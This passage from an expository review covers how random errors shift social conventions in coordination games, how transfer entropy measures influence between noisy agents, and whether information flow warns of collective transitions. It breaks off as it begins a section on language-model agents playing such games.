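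But these experiments can't show whether people err more because they are dissatisfied or because erring costs them less. In the games of Lim and Neary and of Hwang and colleagues, someone who departs alone from a convention earns nothing, so an error costs whatever the person was earning. People who earn little therefore have more reason to be dissatisfied and less to lose. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a bonus like the 10 in the earlier example, which makes people better off at one convention without changing the cost of leaving it. If they then erred less there, dissatisfaction would be the better explanation.

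The kind of error people make can determine the long-run outcome, as Hwang and colleagues prove for their contract game. Uniform errors in both directions favour the contract that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. If people err only by asking for more, uniform errors favour the contract with the highest product of the two payoffs, and logit errors favour equal payoffs. Hwang and colleagues think equal payoffs are the most likely long-run norm, because the errors they observed were mostly demands for more and depended on payoffs. Only one of their five groups had settled on the equal contract after 200 rounds, but they consider that too short to test a long-run prediction.

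Lim and Neary's three games can also be compared. In the table, "directed errors" are errors that people make only towards the convention they prefer.

| Game | Long-run prediction, uniform errors | Long-run prediction, logit choice | Long-run prediction, directed errors | Where the groups eventually settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All b | All b | All b | All b |
| Second | All a | All a | All b | All a |
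| Third | All a | All b | All b | All a |

A model with uniform errors predicts every outcome correctly, even though it describes individual students' errors poorly. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three games and the record is short. But it shows that a model that describes individual errors better can still predict the collective outcome worse.

### Whether errors alone have moved a group

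The clearest case of random errors changing a collective outcome is Mäs and Helbing's first experiment. Most people began with their favourite colour, and the favourites alternated around the ring, so each person had two neighbours who preferred red and two who preferred blue. If everyone had begun with their favourite and never erred, nobody would have changed. With the small bonus, however, two errors can upset this pattern. If two people who prefer blue and have one person between them both choose red, each now has three red neighbours and does better by staying with red. The next person on either side who prefers blue also has three red neighbours, and changes too. Red then spreads around the ring without another error.

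All three groups with the small bonus soon agreed on one colour. With the large bonus, a person abandons their own colour only if all four neighbours have the other one, and all three groups stayed mixed for the full 150 rounds. A logit model with random errors predicted both results, while the same model without errors predicted that all six groups would stay mixed. The small-bonus groups moved from a mixed equilibrium to a convention, but once they had agreed on a colour they kept it until the end, so none of them switched from one convention to another.

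Lim and Neary's groups did move repeatedly between equilibria, even though nobody planted participants or changed the payoffs. Every group settled at more than one equilibrium, and over 200 rounds the groups crossed between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times each. Many of these moves needed few errors. In the first game, about three errors in the same round are enough to upset the split in which everyone chooses their favourite. If each student erred independently at the game's average rate of 10.8 percent, three or more of the 11 who prefer a would err together in about one round in ten.

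Moving away from a convention is much harder. Nine of the 20 students must choose a to upset all b, and independent errors at the same rate would cause this only about once in 9,400 rounds. Only the most volatile group jumped directly from one convention's basin to the other's. All other moves between the two passed through the basin of the split, much like the switches in small steps described earlier. The students' errors also tended to persist and to favour their preferred convention, and some were deliberate signals. Groups of people have changed their shared behaviour without any outside cause, but none of these experiments shows that random errors alone took a group from one convention to another.

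A planted minority can do it reliably. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, let groups of about 20 people establish a convention under a financial incentive. Centola and colleagues had also placed confederates in the groups to promote an alternative, in numbers that differed between conditions. Committed minorities that reached a critical size consistently overturned the convention, and Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* puts that size at a quarter of the group. (The experiment in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* uses another outside cause, a gradual change in what participants prefer.)

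When people see only a limited sample of recent choices, as in Young's model, some see a majority for the alternative by chance. This can explain why a quarter of the group is enough, even though with two equally good conventions the alternative becomes the best response only when half the group uses it. If each person in a large population chooses whatever was more common in a random sample of 11 recent choices, a committed minority of about 24 percent is enough to convert everyone else. With samples of five, about 17 percent is enough.

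Independent errors rarely produce such a minority, and they don't sustain it. If 20 people each err 4 percent of the time, as on the ring, five or more err together in about one round in 1,000, and most of them switch back in the next round. Confederates keep choosing the alternative until others have had time to respond. The students in Lim and Neary's first game repeated an error about half the time, so their errors were more persistent than independent ones but less persistent than the confederates' choices.

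## Measuring influence between noisy agents with transfer entropy

In the experiments on people, the researchers decided who could see whose choices. An observer with only a record of a group's choices has to infer who responds to whom, and the main statistical tool for this is transfer entropy. It measures how much one agent's past reduces uncertainty about another agent's next choice, beyond what the second agent's own past already does.

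### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty here as it did in the derivation of logit choice, but with logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits. If an agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the entropy of its choice is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Schreiber describes entropy as the average number of bits needed to record each choice in the most efficient code. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for an agent who chooses A 90 percent of the time.

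Relevant knowledge lowers the uncertainty. Suppose an agent repeats its last choice 90 percent of the time and changes it otherwise. Over a long period it chooses A and B equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. But an observer who knows the last choice has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about the next one. This remainder is the conditional entropy, H(next choice | what the observer knows). The transfer entropy from agent Y to agent X is the difference between two such remainders:

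T(Y→X) = H(X's next choice | X's past) − H(X's next choice | X's past and Y's past).

The observer decides how many past choices to include, and often takes only the last one from each agent.

Transfer entropy accounts for X's own past because two agents' choices can be correlated without any contact between them. Suppose X and Y both alternate between A and B. Y's last choice predicts X's next one perfectly, so the mutual information between the two, an older measure that ignores X's past, is 1 bit. The transfer entropy is zero because X's own last choice already predicts its next one. Schreiber found the same values in a simulated chain of units, each influencing only the next, when the chain settled into a two-step cycle. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) similarly reports that, for two players in a repeated game, the transfer entropy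 is zero at one passive strategy but the mutual information is not.

### An agent who copies with errors

Suppose Y tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B in each period, and X copies Y's previous choice with error rate e. X's own past does not help predict its next choice, so the uncertainty about that choice is 1 bit. Knowing Y's last choice reduces the uncertainty to the binary entropy h(e). The transfer entropy from Y to X is therefore 1 − h(e) bits.

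| X's error rate | Uncertainty given Y's last choice (bits) | Transfer from Y to X (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The transfer from X to Y is zero at every error rate, because nothing predicts Y's coin. As the error rate goes above 50 percent, the transfer from Y to X rises again, reaching one bit when X always does the opposite of Y. Transfer entropy therefore measures how much X depends on Y, whether or not X imitates Y.

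Even a few errors considerably reduce the transfer entropy from Y to X. Suppose X uses logit choice and earns 1 for matching Y's last choice and nothing otherwise. With β = 3, X errs 4.7 percent of the time and the transfer entropy is 0.72 bits. With β = 1, the error rate rises to 27 percent and the transfer entropy falls to 0.16 bits.

Noise in the follower, X, reduces transfer entropy, but the source, Y, also has to vary for there to be any transfer to measure. If Y always chooses B, the transfer is zero however closely X follows, because Y's past is constant and can't help predict X. If Y chooses A 5 percent of the time and X copies with a 5 percent error rate, the transfer is 0.17 bits, compared with 0.71 bits when Y tosses a fair coin and X has the same error rate. In a population that has settled on a convention, the measured transfer will therefore be small even if agents respond strongly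 to one another.

Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018), in *Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition*, mainly study a group-wide version of transfer entropy near phase transitions. Their model is a grid whose sites follow Glauber dynamics, the physicists' version of logit choice. They note that no information flows when all neighbours agree or when the noise is so high that sites choose at random. Between these extremes, information flows along the boundaries between clusters, where neighbours differ.

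### What monkeys respond to in matching pennies

Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, applied these measures to three rhesus monkeys that had played matching pennies against a computer. The monkey and the computer each chose left or right, and the monkey got a reward if the choices matched. Each monkey played between 28,344 and 70,111 games against each of two algorithms. The first algorithm looked for patterns in the monkey's last four choices and exploited any it found. The second also used the monkey's past rewards. Harré calculated the information in moving windows of 500 games to follow changes in strategy.

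Against the first algorithm, the monkeys' choices depended more and more on the previous game. By the end, knowing the previous game removed nearly the full bit of uncertainty about one monkey's next choice. The best single predictor was whether the monkey had just received a reward. This habit was safe because the first algorithm looked only at past choices and could not detect it. The second algorithm could detect it, and the dependence declined when the monkeys played against that algorithm.

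Harré looked for a strategy called win-stay, lose-switch, for which earlier analyses of the same data had found weak evidence. In matching pennies, a monkey that stays after a win and switches after a loss always copies the computer's last choice. If left and right are equally common, the reward alone then does not help predict the monkey's next choice. Since the reward was the best predictor, Harré found no clear evidence for the strategy. The game before last added a little information, more than in shuffled data, so models in which only the last game matters are slightly wrong.

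The transfer entropy could not show whether the monkeys were responding to the computer's choices or to their rewards. An observer who knows the monkey's last choice can work out the reward from the computer's choice, or the computer's choice from the reward. The transfer entropy from the computer's choices to the monkey therefore equals the transfer entropy from the rewards. Harré concludes that there are limits to what anyone can infer about a player's strategy from behaviour alone.

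### Joint effects and the exclusive-or rule

Suppose a monkey playing against a computer wins when their choices match, and it goes left after every win and right after every loss. Its next choice then depends on whether their last choices matched. If both players choose left and right equally often, neither player's last choice alone predicts the monkey's next one. Both together determine it, so the transfer entropy from the computer to the monkey is 1 bit.

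An exclusive-or rule gives a result that depends only on whether two inputs differ. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use such a rule to argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one agent to another. An observer who started with the computer's past and then added the monkey's would attribute the same bit to the monkey. James, Barnett and Crutchfield conclude that the bit belongs to neither past alone.

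In the second example, agents X and Y each choose by tossing a fair coin, and agent Z follows a rule that combines their choices.

| X's last choice | Y's last choice | Z's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| A | B | A |
| B | A | A |
| B | B | B |

Whether X chose A or B, Z is equally likely to choose either option next. The transfer entropy from X to Z is therefore zero, and so is the transfer entropy from Y to Z, although X and Y together determine Z's choices completely. A researcher who drew a network from the pairwise values would leave all three agents unconnected.

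One remedy is conditional transfer entropy, also called causation entropy, which includes a third agent's past in both remainders. Given Y's past, the transfer from X to Z is 1 bit, so the measure detects the connection. But the transfer from Y to Z given X's past is also 1 bit, and the two add up to 2 bits for a choice with only 1 bit of uncertainty. James and colleagues therefore also object to reading this measure as a flow from one source. They suggest replacing ordinary networks with hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more agents.

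Exclusive-or rules are an extreme case, and agents in coordination games rarely follow them. On the ring of computer users described earlier, a user does best with A if at least one of two neighbours runs it. If each neighbour chose by tossing a coin, the transfer would be 0.31 bits from each and 0.81 bits from both together. The pairwise values would show both links, but their sum would be about a quarter less than the joint influence.

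James and colleagues point out that transfer entropy adds together what the source contributes alone and what it contributes only in combination with the follower's past. Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, separate the two by randomly blurring the follower's past in the way that minimizes the follower's dependence on the source. They treat the remaining dependence as the source's own contribution. Completely blurring the past of the monkey that follows rewards leaves no dependence, so the whole bit is a joint effect. The agent who copies a coin gets the whole transfer from the source, since blurring changes nothing.

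Sattari and colleagues tested the method on simulated moving agents, some of whom had more influence than others. They found that ordinary transfer entropy could misrepresent a leader's influence on a follower even with only two agents. Their method also avoids conditioning on all the other agents, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with two strategies and one past choice each give 2,048 combinations of past choices and next choice to estimate.

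### Measuring the group as a whole

*An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) uses a measure for the whole group instead of assigning information to pairs of agents. It takes the information that the group's past gives about the group's present and subtracts the sum of what each agent's past gives about that agent's own present. In the copying example, the result equals the transfer entropy because neither agent's past gives any information about its own present.

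They applied the measure to data from the same monkey experiments. At a lag of one game, it was 0.100 bits when the computer chose at random, 0.068 bits against the first algorithm and about 0.01 bits against the second. Harré and colleagues explain that the monkeys did better by making their choices depend less on those of an opponent that exploited every pattern. But the value was highest when the computer ignored the monkey, so the monkey's choices depended on the computer's but not the reverse. A high value therefore doesn't show that two agents are working anything out together.

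A second example is a model of three agents, two of which are stuck in mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. The third can see when cooperation would be valuable. At first the measure is zero, because the two defectors always defect. The third agent then learns to change their payoffs so that they cooperate at the right times, and the measure rises to 1 bit. The example shows how the measure behaves in a case designed for it, and isn't evidence about real groups.

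The measure has a serious drawback for populations with conventions, because agreement lowers the score. Suppose two agents always match and change strategy together in 10 percent of periods. The pair's past gives 0.53 bits of information about its present, and each agent's past gives the same 0.53 bits about its own present. The measure subtracts both agents' figures from the pair's, so it subtracts the same information twice and the result is −0.53. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, notes this problem with a related measure and adds separate tests on pairs and triples of agents. Riedl's agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl checked the results against data in which the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses had been scrambled.

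### Prediction without influence

Transfer entropy can be positive between agents that don't interact directly. Suppose Z tosses a fair coin each period, X copies the result one period later and Y copies it two periods later. X's last choice then predicts Y's next one perfectly, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this effect of a common driver. It also describes a chain in which X influences Z and Z influences Y, which also produces transfer entropy from X to Y.

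Conditioning on Z's past removes both effects, as long as the observer knows about Z and goes back far enough in its choices. In the first case, conditioning on Z's last choice isn't enough, because Y responds to the one before it. Schreiber recommended this kind of conditioning when he introduced transfer entropy. In his data from a sleeping patient with breathing problems, more information passed from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but he warned that both might be responding to an outside trigger.

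An agent can also influence another when the transfer entropy between them is zero. If Y always chooses B and X copies Y perfectly, the transfer entropy from Y to X is zero, but X would follow if somebody made Y switch. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues that prediction and causal effect are distinct and that researchers should measure them separately. The surest way to measure a causal effect is to change one agent's behaviour and observe the others, as Centola and colleagues did when they planted confederates in their groups.

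### How much of the past to include

If the observer includes too little history, transfer entropy can indicate influence where there is none. Suppose X repeats the pattern A, A, B, B, and Y independently repeats the same pattern one step later. X's last choice alone doesn't predict its next one, but X's and Y's last choices together do, so the transfer from Y to X is 1 bit. The transfer falls to zero if the observer includes X's last two choices. A short history can also hide a real influence. If X copies what Y did two periods ago, Y's last choice doesn't help predict X's next one, and the measured transfer is zero.

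*Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) recommends, in general, letting the follower's history grow without limit. *Directed Information* (2026) states that a finite history is enough, provided that the next choice does not depend on anything older than the histories the observer included.

Observers who take different amounts of the past into account can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In *The Consensus Problem in Polities of Agents with Dissimilar Cognitive Architectures*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2022) study a population of agents who watch two fluctuating quantities and estimate which has more influence on the other. The agents don't interact, and differ only in how often they sample the data and how many samples they remember. In the model, each quantity is drawn towards the other while noise disturbs both. For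 some strengths of attraction and noise, agents with a high sampling rate conclude that the first quantity has more influence, and agents with a low rate conclude the opposite. The number of samples they remember has a weaker effect, which levels off at about eight samples.

Sowinski and colleagues found the same disagreement in monthly records of carbon dioxide and temperature from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which begin in 1958. Agents with less than about six months of memory would infer that temperature mainly influences carbon dioxide, and agents with longer memories would infer the reverse. Sowinski and colleagues offer this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about the climate. In their model, influence runs both ways, so the agents disagree only about which direction is stronger. But researchers compare the strength of the two directions when they use transfer entropy to tell leaders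 from followers.

### Short records and changing agents

Longer histories require more data because each combination of past choices occurs less often, and chance patterns in sparse data look like transfer. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) simulated pairs of series with two possible values and histories of three steps. With 100 steps of essentially unrelated data, one series appeared to remove about 35 percent of the remaining uncertainty about the other. With 1,000 steps, it appeared to remove about 5 percent.

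The bias is smaller with one-step histories, but it still matters in laboratory experiments. If two unrelated agents toss coins for 150 rounds, the length of the ring experiments, the estimated transfer exceeds 0.029 bits about one time in 20. A real follower with a 40 percent error rate would produce a transfer of 0.029 bits.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the source's choices, which destroys any real connection, and recalculate the transfer. *Renyi's information transfer between financial time series* (2011) describes the effective transfer entropy, which subtracts the shuffled value from the original. Researchers also shuffle many times and accept a link only if the original value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Kirkley's alternative, the reduced transfer entropy, needs no shuffling. It subtracts the bits required to describe how often each combination occurs, so a negative result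 means that using the source's past takes more bits than it saves. In air-quality data from 18 stations in Hong Kong, the shuffling test found 93 links, or 32 after a correction for the number of tests, and Kirkley's measure found even fewer.

The bias also grows with the number of options, so counting combinations is impractical when the choices are pieces of text. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the probabilities instead. The model predicts a person's next post with and without access to another person's recent posts, and the difference between the two predictions is used to estimate the transfer entropy.

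More data does not help if the agents change over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained learning programs in two games for 12,000 rounds. The programs began by choosing entirely at random and gradually reduced their random choices to 2 percent. Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired programs from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. A shuffling test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time reported influence in 100 percent of pairs in one game and 99.95 percent in the other.

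The false alarms arise because both programs become more predictable during training. One program's last choice gives a clue about how far training has progressed, and therefore how the other program is likely to behave. Shuffling the whole record removes this clue, so the original value always looks exceptional. People's error rates also fell with experience in several of the experiments described earlier, so the same problem could affect data on human groups.

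Discarding the first 8,000 rounds reduced the false-alarm rate to 3.05 percent in one game but only to 11.8 percent in the other. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend keeping all the data and shuffling the source's choices only within short blocks of time, so that the shuffled record keeps the trend. Block shuffling brought the rates to 5.25 and 5.50 percent. When they added artificial links of moderate strength to data from the first game, block shuffling detected 82.5 percent of them, while a method that conditioned on training time detected 58 percent. But when four programs learned together in the first game, the false-alarm rate with block shuffling was still 9.8 percent, nearly twice the intended rate.

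## Whether information transfer signals a coming shift

Transfer entropy might also give advance warning of a collective change. If agents influence one another more and more as a population moves from disorder towards a shared behaviour, an observer who measured that influence could anticipate the change. In 2013, Barnett and four colleagues conjectured that information flow through such a population peaks shortly before the change, when no strategy has a lasting majority yet. *Information Flow and Phase Transitions in Complex Dynamical Systems* (Barnett, 2014) describes their test of the conjecture and how a warning based on it would work.

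### The peak in the Ising model

Barnett's team measured the flow through a whole population with global transfer entropy. For N agents, it is

G = (1/N) Σ_i [ H(i's next choice | i's past) − H(i's next choice | everyone's past) ].

This is the transfer entropy from the whole population to one agent, averaged over all agents. If agents respond only to their neighbours, the neighbours' past can replace everyone's past in the formula.

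The team tested the conjecture on the Ising model, using a grid of 512 by 512 sites whose opposite edges join. In terms of a game, each agent earns 1 for every neighbour it matches and uses logit choice, and the temperature T equals 2/β. On a very large grid, one strategy keeps a lasting majority only if T is below a critical temperature of about 2.269. The average transfer between pairs of neighbours peaked at the critical temperature, but global transfer entropy peaked at about 2.354, where neither strategy keeps a lasting majority. Barnett found the second result surprising because nearly everything that peaks in the Ising model does so at the critical temperature.

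The two temperatures are close together. An agent whose four neighbours all agree errs 2.9 percent of the time at the critical temperature and 3.2 percent at the peak.

### Why the flow peaks early

Information passes between agents only when they respond to others whose choices vary. Suppose an agent's four neighbours each choose by tossing a coin. At β = 0.2 the agent hardly responds to them, and the total transfer from all four is 0.03 bits. At β = 0.88, about the critical value on the grid, it is 0.30 bits. If the neighbours each choose A 90 percent of the time, the transfer at β = 0.88 falls to 0.08 bits. As noise falls on the grid, agents respond more strongly but also agree more often, so the transfer first rises and then falls.

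This explains the peak, but not why it comes before the transition. Barnett admitted in 2014 that the team had no really good intuitive explanation. Brown and colleagues later suggested one based on the boundaries between clusters. As noise falls from a high level, agents influence one another more and so form clusters with long boundaries. Eventually one cluster spans the whole grid, and the other strategies survive only in holes inside it. As the noise falls further, these holes shrink, so the boundaries get shorter while influence is still growing. In simulations, average boundary length peaked on the disordered side, as global transfer entropy did. This supports the explanation, although Brown and colleagues assumed, rather than derived, that flow is proportional to boundary length.

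### How far the result extends

The early peak also appears when agents choose by a different rule. In *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics*, Deng, Wu and Guo (2014) replaced logit choice with the Metropolis rule. Under this rule, an agent always accepts a change of strategy that doesn't lower its payoff and sometimes accepts one that does. On grids of up to 256 by 256 sites, global transfer entropy peaked at a temperature of about 2.44, even further from the transition than under logit choice. Pairwise transfer still peaked at the critical temperature.

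A measure that needs only a single snapshot of the grid gives a similar result. In *Anatomy of a Spin*, Vijayaraghavan, James and Crutchfield (2015) divided the randomness in a snapshot into a part private to each agent and a part that agents share. The shared fraction peaked at a temperature of about 2.354, the same temperature that Barnett's team had found. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues hoped this meant that the temperature is a property of the Ising model itself and does not depend on the rule agents use to choose. The Metropolis result is evidence against this, because changing the rule moved the peak in transfer entropy.

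The shape of the network matters more. On a branching network without loops, in which each agent has three neighbours, shared information peaked exactly at the transition. It also peaked for agents in a single line, at a temperature of about 1.01, even though a line has no transition. A peak in shared information therefore doesn't guarantee that a transition is near.

Global transfer entropy is hard to measure because it involves so many agents, but measuring a few may be enough. In *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions*, Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues (2019) looked at one agent and two of its neighbours on a 512 by 512 grid, and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 50 temperatures. They separated the transfer from the two neighbours into redundancy, which either neighbour alone would provide, and synergy, which only the two together provide. If the neighbours are interchangeable, the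 synergy is the transfer from both minus the transfer from one. For the ring of computer users in the previous section, the synergy would be 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits.

Redundancy peaked at the transition and synergy peaked on the disordered side. Pairwise transfer therefore gives no early warning, because it involves only one source and synergy requires at least two. Synergy was strongest for two neighbours on opposite sides of the agent. When Marinazzo and colleagues paired a neighbour with a more distant agent, the synergy was weaker and peaked closer to the transition, and for one such pair it didn't peak early.

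### Flocks and abrupt transitions

The Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking, does not show the early peak. Simulated birds move at constant speed, and at each step every bird takes the average heading of nearby birds, plus a random error, or noise. With little noise they fly in the same direction, and with a lot they scatter. In *Information flow in finite flocks*, Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018) varied the noise, the speed, the size of the flock and the length of the observation.

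In estimates for very long observations of slow birds, global transfer entropy rose as the noise fell towards the transition, then stayed nearly level without peaking down to very low noise, where it was about 0.72 bits. In faster flocks it peaked, but at the transition or on the ordered side, which would be too late to give a warning.

The flow doesn't vanish in an orderly flock because the flock's shared heading keeps wandering. A bird's change of heading is the sum of two parts, an adjustment towards its neighbours and its own random error. At low noise these parts are about equally large, and they shrink together as the noise falls. The neighbours therefore always account for about half the variance of the change. If the change follows a normal distribution and the error a uniform one, the transfer is

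½ log₂(πe × 2 / 6) ≈ 0.75 bits,

whatever the noise level. In a population with only two strategies, by contrast, agents who nearly always agree leave almost nothing to transmit.

In shorter observations of 5,000 steps, information transfer instead peaked at the transition and fell at very low noise, because the flock's heading hadn't had time to wander far. The peak flattened as Brown and colleagues lengthened the observation, so whether a peak appears can depend on how long the observation lasts.

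The peak also gives less advance warning when the transition is abrupt. The Potts model extends the Ising model to more than two strategies. With more than four strategies on a large grid, the leading strategy's share jumps at the transition instead of growing continuously. Brown and colleagues simulated this model with 5, 7 and 10 strategies on grids with sides of 32, 64 and 128 sites. Global transfer entropy peaked on the disordered side in every case. But when they corrected for the difficulty of simulating an abrupt transition, the peak moved quickly towards the transition as they increased the grid size and the number of strategies. On an infinite grid with many strategies, the peak would come at the transition. In the Ising model, the peak stays where it is as the grid grows.

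A very large population that chooses among many possible conventions may therefore get almost no warning. Measuring information transfer also takes more data when there are more strategies. For the transfer from four neighbours to one agent, the possible combinations of past and next choices rise from 64 with two strategies to a million with ten.

### What a warning would require

Barnett describes how an observer might use the early peak in global transfer entropy to anticipate a transition. The observer calculates global transfer entropy and the mutual information between neighbours in a disordered population, using a moving window of recent data. Mutual information peaks at the transition. Both measures rise slowly at first. When global transfer entropy starts to fall while mutual information continues to rise, the observer expects a transition soon.

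The method works only if a slow change, such as a change in the noise level, is moving the population towards the transition. If T fell by 0.01 per week in the Ising model, global transfer entropy would peak eight or nine weeks before the transition. The observer would have less warning than this, because a peak is recognisable only after the measure has clearly begun to fall. If the noise fell to just below the level at which the peak occurs and then rose again, the observer would see the same signal, but no transition would follow.

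The method also works in only one direction. If noise slowly increases in a population that already has a convention, the population reaches the transition before global transfer entropy peaks, so the convention has already disappeared when the measure starts to fall. An observer might still treat the earlier rise as a warning, but the rise doesn't show how far away the transition is.

Researchers have nevertheless applied these ideas to markets. Deng and colleagues compare the ordered state to a bubble or a crash, in which many stocks move in the same direction, and suggest that a peak in information flow could show that one is near. Bossomaier, Barnett and Harré (2013) review evidence that mutual information peaks around stock market crashes in *Information and phase transitions in socio-economic systems*. They extend the approach to social networks and to how people change strategy as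 they become experts. But a measure that peaks during a crash doesn't help forecast it. Bossomaier and colleagues warn that the exact timing of a transition is very hard to predict, and that mutual information doesn't show whether a system is moving towards order or away from it.

Changing conditions are also a problem here, as they were for the learning programs described earlier. Bossomaier and colleagues point out that short time windows contain too little data and long ones mix different conditions, so either can produce a false result.

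According to Marinazzo and colleagues, a team led by Bossomaier has since used global transfer entropy to predict stock market crashes. Because crashes are rare, a measure can easily fit the few on record by chance. A convincing test would set the alarm rule in advance and count false alarms as well as correctly predicted crashes.

### When noise helps a group follow a changing environment

Noise can prevent agents from agreeing, but in a changing environment it can also help a group abandon a convention that is no longer the best one. Physicists call this kind of effect stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a system respond to a signal that would otherwise be too weak to move it.

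Meyer (2017), in *Optimal information transfer and stochastic resonance in collective decision making*, analyses a general model of group decisions that includes how ant colonies choose between food sources. Ants recruit each other to a source, so a colony can stay committed to it after a better one appears. Meyer shows that there is a best level of noise in the ants' communication, which depends on how fast the environment changes.

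The dormitory of ten students shows why. Suppose the payoffs of systems A and B swap at regular intervals. As in the version without inertia, it takes four errors in the same period to leave the worse system and seven to leave the better one. The table gives the average share of students using the better system after each round of errors.

| Error rate | Payoffs swap every 100 periods | Payoffs swap every 1,000 periods |
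|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 55% | 84% |
| 20% | 75% | 79% |
| 30% | 68% | 69% |

If students rarely make errors, the dormitory hardly ever switches, so it is on the better system only half the time. Frequent errors make it switch soon after the payoffs swap, but they also leave many students using the wrong system at any moment. Of the error rates in the table, 20 percent is best if the payoffs swap every 100 periods and 10 percent is best if they swap every 1,000. In a more stable environment, a group does better with fewer errors because the longer wait for enough of them to coincide matters less.

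Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki (2017), in *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, apply the same idea to a slime mould, a brainless organism that can choose between routes. In their model, noise lets the slime mould adapt to brief changes in risk while its behaviour stays generally stable. They propose an experiment to test this on living slime mould.

Stochastic resonance makes some switches partly predictable. In the dormitory with a 20 percent error rate, the students switch strategy about eight periods after the payoffs swap, on average. But the observer predicts this from the change in payoffs, without measuring the flow of information among the students.

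### Jumps at constant noise

A spontaneous switch between conventions needs no change in payoffs or noise level. In Barnett's example, a 32 by 32 Ising grid just on the ordered side of the transition, the majority flipped repeatedly from one direction to the other at a fixed temperature. Barnett's warning scenario doesn't apply to such flips because no slow trend precedes them. Other common warning signs, such as slower recovery from disturbances, have the same limitation. Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2022) note in *Cascades towards noise-induced transitions on networks revealed using information flows* that these methods usually assume something is driving the system towards a critical point.

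Theory can still predict the average waiting time. *Sequential noise-induced escapes for oscillatory network dynamics* (Creaser, Tsaneva-Atanasova and Ashwin, 2017) cites Kramers' standard formula for the mean time that a system with a potential takes to escape from a stable state when noise is low. The paper studies networks in which one node's escape can change the escape rates of others, using an idealised model of how epileptic seizures begin. Such an average can be used to calculate the probability of a switch within a given period, but not to predict exactly when it will happen. In the original dormitory, where students leave all B after 78 periods on average, the chance of a switch within the next ten periods is always about 12 percent.

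Van Elteren and colleagues looked for signs of an approaching switch in networks of ten nodes that follow logit choice at a fixed noise level. They grouped the possible states by how many nodes had changed sides, and calculated how much information each node's present state contains about the future of the whole network. They separated information that fades quickly from information that lasts.

Nodes with few neighbours usually changed first, because fewer neighbours influenced them to keep their current strategy. Their changes made better-connected nodes more likely to change. The lasting information was low while the network was near a convention, rose as it approached the midpoint, and peaked there. Most attempts to switch then failed, and the network returned to its previous convention.

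In one network with a dense core and a thin tail, these failures made a tail node about as informative at the midpoint as a well-connected core node. The network usually ended up on the side the core node was on, and on the opposite side from the tail node, because the tail node had changed early in an attempt to switch and such attempts usually failed.

The work identifies where a switch is likely to start, which could help someone prevent or encourage one. It is less useful as a warning. The lasting information rises because the network is closer to the midpoint, which an observer who can see all the nodes could learn by counting. The calculation also requires the probability of moving between every pair of states. Ten nodes have 1,024 states, so there are about a million probabilities.

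Counting users gives a short warning of a shift. In the dormitory with inertia, each student reconsiders in only half of the periods and errs 10 percent of the time. A is the better choice once four students use it.

| A users now | Chance of reaching four in the next period | Chance of reaching four within five periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 26% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 32% |

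With three A users, the dormitory is ten times as likely to cross the threshold in the next period as with none, but an alarm raised whenever there were three would still be false 87 percent of the time. The starting count also soon stops helping to predict a crossing. If the dormitory hasn't crossed after four periods, its chance of crossing in the fifth is about 5 percent, whether it began with three A users or none.

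No measure of information flow could do better in this model. The next state depends only on the present number of A users and on who reconsiders and who errs next. The errors are independent of earlier events, so an observer can't predict them from the record. If real errors persist or spread between people, as some did in the experiments on people, the record contains more clues. An observer could then use transfer entropy to find those clues, but would be predicting from the part of the behaviour that isn't random.

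An observer can detect a change in the risk of a switch at any time, only by counting how often students depart from their best response. If this error rate rises from 5 to 10 percent in the original dormitory, the expected wait to leave the all-B state falls from about 970 periods to 78.

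## Switching in populations of language-model agents

Researchers studying groups of people have to estimate error rates from recorded choices. With a language model, they can often read the probability of each choice directly and rerun the same population thousands of times. Several teams have therefore used language models as the agents in coordination games. Each agent is a separate copy of a model that receives a prompt describing the game and its recent history, then replies with a choice.

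### Where the noise enters

A language model gives a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next in its reply, and a program then draws one at random. If the options in a game have scores w_i, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(w_i / T) / Σ_j exp(w_j / T),

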